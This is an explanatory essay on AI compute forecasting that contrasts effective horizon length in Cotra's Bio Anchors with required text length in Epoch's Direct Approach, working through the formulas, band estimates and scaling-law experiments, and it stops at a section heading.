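# Horizon length in Bio Anchors and text length in the Direct Approach: two length assumptions in AI compute forecasts

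## What are the two methods, and where does a length enter each?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition goes back to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that works on AI risk among other causes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects several alternative definitions, including one under which AI counts as transformative once it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work.

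In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, quantified Karnofsky's idea as economic growth ten times faster than today's. An economy that now doubles roughly every 25 years would double every two and a half. Cotra defended leaving everything else vague because Open Philanthropy wanted to single out the consequences it cared about without first settling whether they would come from one program or many, or whether the program could love. But nobody can estimate the cost of an unspecified machine, so Cotra forecast something narrower, a single trained model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it.

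Cotra (2020) introduced Bio Anchors, and Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) set out a rival method, which they later called the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Both methods estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and both need as an input a length that nobody has measured well. In Bio Anchors, this is how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped, while in the Direct Approach it is how much text a judge must read before telling the model's writing from a human expert's.

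### From computation to a date

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each model took about seventy times as much computation as the one before. Forecasters also speak of orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten.

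Part of the appeal of training compute is that it has a unit, which "data" and "algorithms" lack. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, gave further reasons in a 2022 guide to Cotra's work. Several of the designs behind deep learning's successes had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more compute. The compute used in large training runs had also grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of 44 since 2012. But compute is not the only possible bottleneck. Karnofsky pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a developer must also find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could prove prohibitively difficult.

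To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster projects spending on a training run, the FLOP a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the first two gives the physical FLOP a developer can afford in a given year. Multiplying that by the accumulated gain in algorithmic efficiency gives what Epoch AI, in the forecasting model it built on the Direct Approach, calls effective FLOP. TAI becomes achievable in the first year in which effective FLOP exceed the requirement. Cotra assumed in 2020 that hardware prices would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discussed a comparison by a critic named Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated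 the yearly growth of effective compute. An error of that sort changes the date but not the requirement, which is the only place either length enters.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers show it examples, score its guesses and slightly adjust the parameters so that later guesses score better. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In basic training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Models that generate text this way, one token at a time, are called autoregressive.

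The score is the cross-entropy loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. L is the average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better.

Researchers have found that L falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. A formula fitted to that regularity is a scaling law. Both Barnett and Besiroglu's paper and Epoch's later forecasting model use the one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

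L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants A and B scale the loss from having too small a model and too little data, and the exponents α and β set how fast each of those losses shrinks as N and D grow. Epoch AI's central values are 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so ten times as many parameters cut the second term by a factor of about 2.2, and ten times as much data cuts the third by about 1.9. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which more scale can remove.

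Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. Training one with 10^11 parameters on 10^12 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as GPT-3 took.

The formula does not link a value of L to the ability to do a job. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had long thought performance on particular tasks could not be predicted reliably, and showed that a simple power law in the training budget describes accuracy on several popular benchmarks. But predicting benchmark accuracy is still far from predicting economic transformation. A forecaster who wants a compute requirement for TAI has to connect the two somehow, and Cotra did so through a comparison with the brain.

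### Bio Anchors

Cotra told Filan that earlier writers in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power, projected when a computer that powerful would become cheap, and dated human-level AI accordingly, mostly to between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the larger expense of training, which is the search for a program that makes such a computer behave like a mind.

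Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says the work was done between May 2019 and July 2020. The report came out on 18 September 2020, when Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked LessWrong readers for comments and warned that the numbers were still changing. Open Philanthropy wanted the report to help it judge whether there was a plausible case for TAI within 10 to 20 years. A good case would justify spending more on AI risk and placing more specific bets on which institutions and kinds of model would matter.

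Bio Anchors starts from an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith reasoned that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing does the work of one to ten operations. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much compute per second as the brain, because human engineers tend to build less efficiently than evolution does.

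A model can run much faster or slower than a person, so comparing it with a brain requires a common unit of time. Cotra uses the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read about three or four words of ordinary prose per second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second, but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does.

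It isn't obvious how much computation "trained" the human brain, so Cotra divided her probability among six possible answers. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment for less efficient engineering. | 10^28 | 5% |
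| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain learns from data points that each last 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds. | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same network needs data points of 1,000 to a million subjective seconds, or up to about 12 days. | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network needs data points of a million to a billion subjective seconds, or up to about 32 years. | 10^37 | 20% |
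| Genome | The model computes as much as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and each data point lasts years. | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation that animal nervous systems performed since the first neurons. | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The three horizon rows are the neural network anchors, and together they carry 65% of the weight. They share a network and a training method. The network's size determines how many FLOP each subjective second takes, and its parameter count determines, through a scaling law, how many data points it needs. The remaining variable is how long one data point lasts. Cotra gave Filan a range of possibilities: one word for a language model, with immediate feedback on the guess; a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss; an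 hour spent on a hard math problem before looking up the answer; or an animal's whole life, after which the only feedback is whether it reproduced.

Cotra calls this quantity the effective horizon length, H. It is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research summary from Epoch, compares two everyday tasks. Someone balancing a pole on one hand learns within a fraction of a second whether the last movement was good, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision was. The two horizons could differ by as much as eight orders of magnitude, and if training compute rises in proportion to the horizon, so could the compute needed to learn the tasks. In Epoch AI's rounded figures, each step from one horizon anchor to the next multiplies the length of a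 data point by 1,000 and the central estimate by about 300.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu, both then at Epoch, published their paper in February 2023 with Bio Anchors in mind. They objected that Cotra's model had many free variables, produced a range of requirements more than 20 orders of magnitude wide (Cotra herself put it at about 22), and was hard to test because it made no predictions about AI short of human level. They wanted a method with fewer guesses, tied to a quantity that laboratories already measure. When Barnett announced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI, but he hoped it could still be a better foundation than the existing models, which he thought were probably worse.

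The Direct Approach does not use the brain as a reference point. It assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence": if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as good at the work as the expert, because any defect would have given it away. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. The converse fails, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would mistake for a human's. Imitation is therefore sufficient for competence but not necessary, and a developer might reach TAI with less compute by another route. For this reason, Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on compute. It does not predict how much compute TAI will actually take.

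Under the scaling law, a model would need infinite computation to reach a loss of E, so perfect imitation is impossible. Some imperfection must therefore be tolerated, and the text length sets how much. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a scientific manuscript came from a scientist or a model. A paragraph is enough to identify a poor model, but each sentence from a good one provides so little evidence that the judge may finish the manuscript still unsure. For a model to count as transformative, a judge must need, on average, at least k tokens to identify its text, where k is the required text length. Barnett and Besiroglu call this quantity k-performance.

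A larger k requires a better model because the judge accumulates evidence with each token. To go undetected over a longer text, the model must give the judge less evidence per token. In the Direct Approach, this evidence per token is the reducible loss, and the scaling law converts a target for the reducible loss into parameters and training tokens, and therefore into FLOP.

Epoch used automated science as its test for transformative AI and based k on the length of a typical paper, about 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages at 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token). This choice of k treats writing papers as a proxy for doing research, which Barnett defended on the ground that a sound paper requires someone to have got the hypotheses, experiments and data right. The choice also treats one paper as a proxy for a career's worth. The mathematics doesn't determine how many papers k should cover, and Convergence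 Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* raised the possibility that a model should have to fool the judge over a larger body of literature.

### One quantity or two

Each method's compute requirement depends on a length that its creators considered a serious weak point. According to Epoch AI, Cotra regarded H as the largest source of uncertainty in Bio Anchors, but she told Filan that the brain's computing speed was the most important parameter and the horizon the second. These remarks are compatible. The brain estimate affects every anchor, but she put its uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude, whereas H ranges over nine. Barnett and Besiroglu suspected that uncertainty about k might be larger than uncertainty about the scaling law itself.

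A reader could easily take the effective horizon length, H, and the required text length, k, for the same quantity. Barnett's announcement uses "horizon length" for the required text length, and a scientific paper is a natural example of a long task under either method. If H and k measure the same property of a task, an experiment on human judges would help estimate H in Bio Anchors, and an experiment on training compute would help estimate k in the Direct Approach. If they don't, a forecaster who carries a number from one method to the other could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Are H and k one quantity or two, and which of them makes its method's forecast wide?

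## What is effective horizon length, and how does it multiply training compute?

The effective horizon length, H, is defined as the average amount of data needed to tell, at a given level of confidence, that a small change to a model has made a difference that isn't due to chance. A developer collects this data by running the old and new versions of the model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible for a transformative model.

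AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, quotes Cotra's full definition in *Beyond The Last Horizon* as the earliest discussion of AI horizons it knows of. Cotra lists several things that lengthen H. True feedback may arrive rarely, and the developer may have to use a noisy or biased substitute in the meantime. An action may take a long time to play out, or its result may depend heavily on luck. Some very important inputs are also rare, so a model could process a great deal of data before meeting one. Cotra expected longer horizons in reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards, than in tasks where it only predicts data, though she thought H could vary widely within each kind. Epoch AI gives a simple example of a short horizon, in which a model reads a sentence and answers true or false, and H might be the length of the sentence.

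### Data, time, or time per data point?

The unit of H puzzled some of the draft's readers. H is defined as an amount of data, but Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, and her formula uses subjective seconds per data point.

Data and subjective time are interchangeable here because Cotra defines a subjective second by how much data a person takes in. The conversion is easy for reading but harder for a task with no obvious human rate of intake. H is defined "per data point" because Cotra treats the total training data as the product of H, the size of one useful piece of feedback, and the number of such pieces the model needs.

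A harder problem is that the definition, taken literally, gives even next-word prediction a long horizon. A tiny change to one parameter barely moves the average loss, so a developer would need a great many words to detect the effect. Yet Cotra puts the horizon for learning to write roughly sensible English at close to one token. The discrepancy doesn't matter if it is about the same factor for every task, because she estimates the number of data points from existing models, and that estimate already includes any constant factor.

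It matters which difficulties go into H and which stay in the estimate taken from existing models. In her interview with Filan, Cotra separated noise from horizon using ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task. Suppose the model gets feedback on only one image in ten. It needs more images to get the same signal, but it can process them all in parallel because no guess depends on an earlier one. A robot making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour before anyone can score the result, and parallel processing can't shorten that sequence. The coffee task has less noise than the altered ImageNet task but a longer horizon.

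Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that horizons would stay the same, since they had been growing. Reinforcement learning systems usually discount later rewards, and the discount rate implies how far into the future rewards still affect a system's choices. By her account, this horizon was 7 seconds for systems that played Atari games in 2015, and 5 to 10 minutes for those playing the strategy games Dota and StarCraft in 2020. Her written report puts the Dota system's horizon at only about two minutes, so the figure is uncertain even for a system already built and studied.

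H therefore has a narrower meaning in the interview than in the original definition. In the narrower sense, H is how long someone must watch the model act, one step after another, before giving it a meaningful score. Sparse labels on independent images count towards H under the original definition but not in the narrower sense. The narrower sense makes the formula easier to follow, and a forecaster who also includes noise in H risks counting it twice.

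### The formula term by term

For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimates training compute as

Train FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point, and K·P^α is the number of data points. The units cancel to leave FLOP.

Cotra's central value for F is 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain.

Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and in common designs each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per pass. Cotra used human rates to estimate how many passes a transformative model would need per second. A synapse fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. English speakers talk at about 2.5 words a second and read at about 4. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds correspond to 4 to 10 actions a second. She settled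 on 0.1 to 10 passes per second, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. With F at 10^16, that implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter, a little above the middle of the range, because developers would try to keep the parameter count down to need less data. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

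K and α come from a scaling law for data. With Cotra's central value of 0.8 for α, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points, compared with ten times as many if α were 1. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, raising the parameter count to the power 0.8 gives 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by a K of 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter.

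With these values, F × K·P^α comes to about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP per subjective second of H. If the right task gives useful feedback every subjective second, that is the total training compute required. If feedback takes a subjective hour, the requirement is 3,600 times larger, and at 32 subjective years it reaches about 6.5 × 10^39 FLOP.

Multiplying by H in this way assumes that a long data point teaches the model no more than a short one. An hour-long attempt at a maths problem, marked only "right" or "wrong", counts as one data point, as does a single guess at the next word. Experiments such as those in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* provide evidence on whether training compute scales this way.

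### The three bands

Cotra split the range of H into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, a division she called somewhat arbitrary. Within each band, H is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. The bottom of the range is close to the shortest horizons in existing machine learning, and the top is longer than a human ancestor took to grow up and reproduce. The table's formula column shows 6.5 × 10^30 multiplied by the median H of each band.

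| Band | Range of H (subjective seconds) | Median H | Formula (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Epoch AI's summary (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 10^32 |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 10^37 |

Cotra's text starts the long band at 8.8 subjective hours, which must be a slip. That figure is the median of the medium band. She wrote that all three bands span three orders of magnitude, and she gives the long band a median of one year. Starting at 8.8 hours would make the long band four and a half orders of magnitude wide, with a median of about two months. A lower bound of a million subjective seconds, or about 12 days, fits both of her statements.

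The formula's results are higher than Cotra's medians by a factor of about 20 for the short band, 7 for the medium and 2 for the long. Cotra gave the inputs probability distributions and calculated the distribution of the result, whose median need not equal the product of the separate medians, especially when one uncertain quantity is the exponent of another, as α is of P. Small changes in α have large effects at this scale. With K fixed, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.75 cuts the number of data points by a factor of five. Cotra noted that doubt about the exponent matters less for the genome anchor, because its parameter count is close to that of models people have already trained. A network of 3 × 10^14 parameters is far larger than those models.

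Epoch AI and Cotra print different medians for the short and long bands, probably because they round differently. The typical H rises by a factor of 1,000 from one band to the next, so the compute should too. The middle band's median is 3 × 10^34, which implies 3 × 10^31 for the short band and 3 × 10^37 for the long one. Both are about halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, so they can reasonably be rounded either way. Cotra gives 10^31 and 10^38, while Epoch AI gives 10^32 and 10^37. As a result, adjacent bands differ by a factor of about 3,000 in Cotra's figures and about 300 in Epoch AI's, although the model behind both implies about 1,000.

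### The case for a long horizon

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from what a transformative model would have to do. A model trained in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. She saw two broad ways it could do this. It could take over a wide range of jobs almost at once, which would require picking up new skills at work as a human employee does. Or it could speed up research and development by much more than ten times, which would require mastering new fields with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Either way, it would need to learn new things about as efficiently as people do.

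The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is nowhere near that efficient. It applies the same update rule to every batch of examples. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000 of Dota. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimated would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, and Cotra doubted that they would soon design a replacement by hand that learned as well as a human.

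Developers might instead use meta-learning, in which SGD searches for a model that has its own internal way of learning, possibly far more sophisticated than SGD itself. Cotra thought something similar had happened in animals. Bees, mice, crows and dogs can all learn things their ancestors never encountered, and a dog can learn over several months to guide a blind person. Natural selection presumably shaped the brain structures behind this ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. The feedback came when an animal reproduced or failed to. The natural first guess is therefore that a developer would need about one animal generation to tell which of two similar models learns better.

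The long-horizon argument makes a weaker claim than the evolution anchor. It uses evolution only to set the interval between pieces of feedback, not the total computation, and assumes that SGD then searches as efficiently as it does on ordinary tasks.

To show that the idea was consistent with the evidence in 2020, Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumed a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The scaling law then gives 6.5 × 10^10 data points, and multiplying this by H and the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost $200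 million. The equation in her text mistakenly uses 10^11 as the parameter count. That would give 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion, so she evidently used the correct count to calculate her answer.

It is not surprising that meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, since nobody would have paid $200 million for a program that was good at learning video games. The lack of success is therefore consistent with the long-horizon view, but it does little to support it. Researchers would have seen the same result if meta-learning were impossible with SGD, or if it worked with short data points but needed a much larger model.

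Cotra also described two forms that long-horizon training might take. In the first, many copies of a model could interact in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, and benefit from outwitting and allying with one another as early humans did. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, with teams of agents that developed their own strategies for playing hide-and-seek. In the second, the model might spend a few subjective years on ordinary work, such as proving a theorem or writing a novel, before a person judged the result. Training would take far too long if the model ran at human speed, so Cotra assumed it would perform thousands of forward passes per second and fit those years into a few hours. At that speed, it could interact with real people for only a tiny part of its training.

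### Ways to shorten the horizon

The guess that the horizon is one generation long assumes that a developer has no better source of feedback than natural selection had. Natural selection cannot reward an animal halfway through its life for promising behavior, but a developer can reward a model whenever doing so seems useful.

One way to do so is imitation, which is also the criterion behind the Direct Approach. A model can learn from records of what experts did, getting feedback on each step by comparing its choice with theirs. Another way is human feedback. Cotra compares it to how adults get children to brush their teeth or do homework. The child wants approval now, while the adult knows what will be beneficial in twenty years. A person doesn't have to score every action. If recognising good behaviour takes far fewer parameters than producing it, a modest number of human judgements can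 train a small reward model, which can then score a large model's actions many times over.

Both methods depend on someone already knowing which short-term behaviour leads to good long-term results. The expert or parent has already learned this over the long horizon, so the model can learn it with less compute. That works well for most existing jobs. It is less clearly possible for research in a field where nobody yet knows which first steps lead to good results, and such research was one of Cotra's two routes to a transformative impact.

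A model might also build long decisions out of short inferences. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a series of short inferences about the offer, the company's value and its prospects of finding more customers. A developer could train a model to make such inferences, have it chain many of them into a decision, and then train it to produce the final decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through many possible moves and then learning to imitate the result of its search.

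Some skills may carry over to longer tasks without further training. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained to add numbers with more and more digits would eventually learn to add numbers of any length, because learning the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to do well at all sizes. People also make plans that run well beyond the length of a generation, which is some evidence that skills can carry over in this way.

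Long-horizon skills may also be simple, so that a model needs few examples of them. In Cotra's toy example, an agent has to control a complicated body and also choose a direction. Walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward, and nothing else does. Learning to walk is hard but gives feedback quickly, while "keep going left" is trivial to represent but takes 10,000 steps to confirm. If the agent needs N examples of the short kind and M of the long kind, then

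H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short examples and a hundred long ones, H is about 2 steps. Cotra thought OpenAI's Dota system might be a real example. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system won with a much shorter horizon because its fast combat was good enough to make up for mediocre strategy. She was unsure how well the toy example applies to real networks, since nobody knows how to measure what fraction of a network goes to each skill, or whether it makes sense to describe a network that way.

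The choice of task can also reduce training compute. Part of a venture capitalist's work is a series of separate episodes, each spent learning about a company and deciding whether to invest. A model could be superhuman at that and leave the long professional relationships to people. In some tasks, the model only needs to act at the start, and a simulation can then run until the outcome is clear. Simulating the environment should take much less compute than running the model, so most of the long wait would add little to the total.

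A task's effective horizon may be shorter than the time the task takes. Cotra's example is customer service calls, which last a few minutes. Much of what a model has to learn for them is how to produce idiomatic English, and it gets feedback on that with nearly every token. Most replies also depend on what the customer has just said rather than on how the call will end. Cotra thought it likely that models with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour.

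Cotra expected developers to combine these tactics, but only after taking time to build the tools and know-how. She thought it more plausible that they would get H down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves this out and keeps the probabilities of the three bands the same in every year. She acknowledged that a more accurate version would raise the probability of short horizons over time, which would make the forecast date earlier.

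### When a model needs several horizons at once

Every large model learns over more than one horizon. A language model has to learn grammar, which shows up within a few words, and that a character's name must stay the same throughout a novel. The H in the formula therefore has to be an average over all the data points, and a few data points with very long horizons can dominate it. Cotra had heard three views of what that average would be.

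On one view, short-horizon training accounts for nearly all of the compute. A model that learns to predict text or video gets constant feedback and picks up concepts that carry over to other work. A little extra training then brings it to human level on long tasks, so H stays close to its value for ordinary language modelling.

On the opposite view, some share p of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to consist of long experiences, because a model can learn to master complex skills over months only by practising over months. H is then at least p times the length of those experiences. If 1% of the data points last a year, H is more than three and a half days even if the rest take no time. The longest experiences also dominate the average when the data is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude. With a tenth of the data points at each power of ten from one second to a billion, H is about 3.5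 years.

The AI Futures Project guesses that AI training is perhaps 90% next-token prediction, 9% short coding problems and essays, and 1% everything else. If those are shares of data points and each data point in the last 1% takes ten hours, H is about six minutes. Developers don't simply add more long tasks, the group says, because a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, whereas a billion next-token predictions are easy to collect.

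An intermediate view is that skills learned on short tasks transfer only partly to longer ones. Cotra models this with ten groups of data points lasting 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds. A fraction q of all the data goes to the shortest group, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, and the longest group gets whatever is left. A high q means the model needs few long examples once it has learned from short ones. Cotra gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

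| q | Share of data points lasting a billion seconds | H | Share of H from those data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 11% |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts both H and the compute requirement by a factor of about 150,000. Each group's data points last ten times as long as the previous group's, so the longest group accounts for most of the average unless the number of data points falls nearly tenfold at each step. At q = 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these account for more than half of H. A forecaster can use the model to state a belief about transfer between skills, but nobody has measured q.

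The genome anchor can serve as a limit on how much long-horizon learning there is to do. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and everything the brain inherited from natural selection had to fit into it. If only that many parameters need long data points, Cotra's scaling law gives about 2 × 10^10 long data points, a tiny fraction of the 6.5 × 10^14 data points that the whole network needs. At her average of five subjective years each, they would bring the overall H to about an hour and a half, in the lower part of the medium band.

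Cotra found this use of the genome more convincing than the idea that researchers could quickly design a network with so few parameters, but she remained somewhat sceptical of it. If only a mouse-sized genome had to learn over long horizons, teaching a model to pick up video games would have cost just two or three million dollars in 2020, assuming one hour-long data point per parameter. Researchers had tried meta-learning and had not produced such a model. This is better evidence than the $200 million estimate provides, because a laboratory could easily have afforded the cheaper experiment, though it still assumes that somebody had tried the right experiment.

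Cotra began the project leaning towards the view that long-horizon training would dominate. By the end she was very unsure which of the three views was right, and she thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

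## Does training cost really grow with horizon length?

Under Cotra's formula, learning a task takes a thousand times as much compute if its feedback takes a thousand times as long. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch examined whether forecasters can rely on that. Villalobos stated the idea as a general law in which the compute needed to learn a task equals its horizon length times a power of the model's size, with the same exponent for every task.

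Villalobos found some theoretical support for Cotra's formula. Results in statistical learning theory, some mathematical models of scaling laws and proofs about very simple networks suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters, with an exponent of 1 rather than Cotra's 0.8. But researchers dispute how far learning theory applies to deep networks. The argument for multiplying by the horizon length, H, comes from reinforcement learning (RL). Training adjusts the parameters along a gradient, a direction estimated from a batch of attempts, and the estimate gets noisier as the horizon lengthens. If its variance doubles, the developer needs twice as many attempts to get an equally precise estimate.

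The measured exponents disagree widely. Villalobos didn't think this refuted the hypothesis, because many of the measurements were probably wrong. OpenAI's 2020 figures for images and other data came from experiments like those that had already given a poor answer for language. The most careful measurement for language, the Chinchilla law, did give an exponent of 1. But if world-class teams can get an exponent wrong, a forecaster has little hope of measuring a horizon. Villalobos called the evidence weak but concluded that nobody could use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute needed for TAI.

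In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, asked whether the argument rested on the scattered exponents. He split Cotra's median of roughly 10^35 FLOP into 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^5 subjective seconds per data point and 10^14 data points. By his mental arithmetic, exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 could put the number of data points anywhere from 10^7 to 10^24. Villalobos replied that the exponent was more likely than not to be 1, and that the 10^5 was harder to estimate. Only a handful of organisations could measure it by experiment, and only for existing training methods. Estimating it by reasoning about the task would probably give too high a figure, since someone learning to run a company gets a lot of feedback in much less than months or years. Villalobos would keep Cotra's broad distribution over H and perhaps lean towards its short end.

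Kokotajlo trusted the scaling laws more, but found it plausible that longer tasks need fewer data points, especially if a model learns by imitation first. He called this a big part of why he expected TAI sooner than Cotra did. If the number of data points falls as H rises, compute grows more slowly than H.

### A test with handwritten digits

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon while keeping the task the same, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model receives a random digit, labels it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Its label doesn't affect the next digit, so the natural horizon is a single step.

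They lengthened the horizon by handicapping the learning algorithm. It credited each label with its own reward plus all later ones, each multiplied by a factor γ for every step of delay. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon length h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each label gets only its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, so a label also gets credit or blame for hundreds of later digits.

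Those later rewards are pure noise. A reward k steps later adds γ^(2k) times the variance of one reward, and the terms sum to

added variance = γ²/(1 − γ²) × reward variance = ¼(h + 1/h − 2) × reward variance

This is zero at h = 1 and about 64 times the variance of a single reward at h = 256. The gradient's variance therefore has a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows almost linearly with h. The number of samples needed should follow a + b × h, where a is not zero.

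Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on about 34 million digits each and counted how many digits each network took to reach 99% accuracy. The count was close to linear in h, though less so for larger networks and shorter horizons. At the shortest horizons the count fell as h rose, which they suspected was a tuning fault.

The fixed part matters a great deal at these lengths. Hilton and colleagues' fitted equations give the compute budget at which each network size is the best choice. Raising h from 1 to 256 multiplies that budget by only about 2 for a network of 62,000 parameters and about 5 for one of 987,000. Compute should become proportional to h once the noise adds more compute than learning the digits requires, but the researchers were unsure whether any realistic tasks reach that point.

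Hilton and colleagues concluded that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient of the scaling law, not the exponent. The raw fits support this less clearly. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.80 at h = 1, but 0.66 at h = 256. In Cotra's terms, the exponent linking data to parameters rose from 0.25 to 0.53. Between a million parameters and her 3 × 10^14, that difference would multiply the data requirement by about 200. Hilton and colleagues attributed the change to under-training, since the larger networks with long horizons had not reached their most efficient point when training stopped. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the evidence for a constant exponent depend partly on discounting the measured change.

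Results from more complicated games fit the same pattern. A network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with h = 1, although the two exponents are similar. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tuned their training settings for each compute budget. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot, a shooting game, and 0.43 in Craftax, a dungeon game. At 10^18 FLOP, the best Craftax model used about one-fourteenth as much compute per frame as the best Starpilot model, so it trained on about 14 times as many frames.

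The hypothesis predicts these similar exponents and different coefficients. But the coefficients could differ for reasons unrelated to H, because Zheng and colleagues used the same discount rate in both games but different network designs, and did not measure either game's effective horizon. Their exponents also imply that data grows as roughly the 1.3 power of model size, considerably faster than Cotra assumed.

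### One reward for a long attempt

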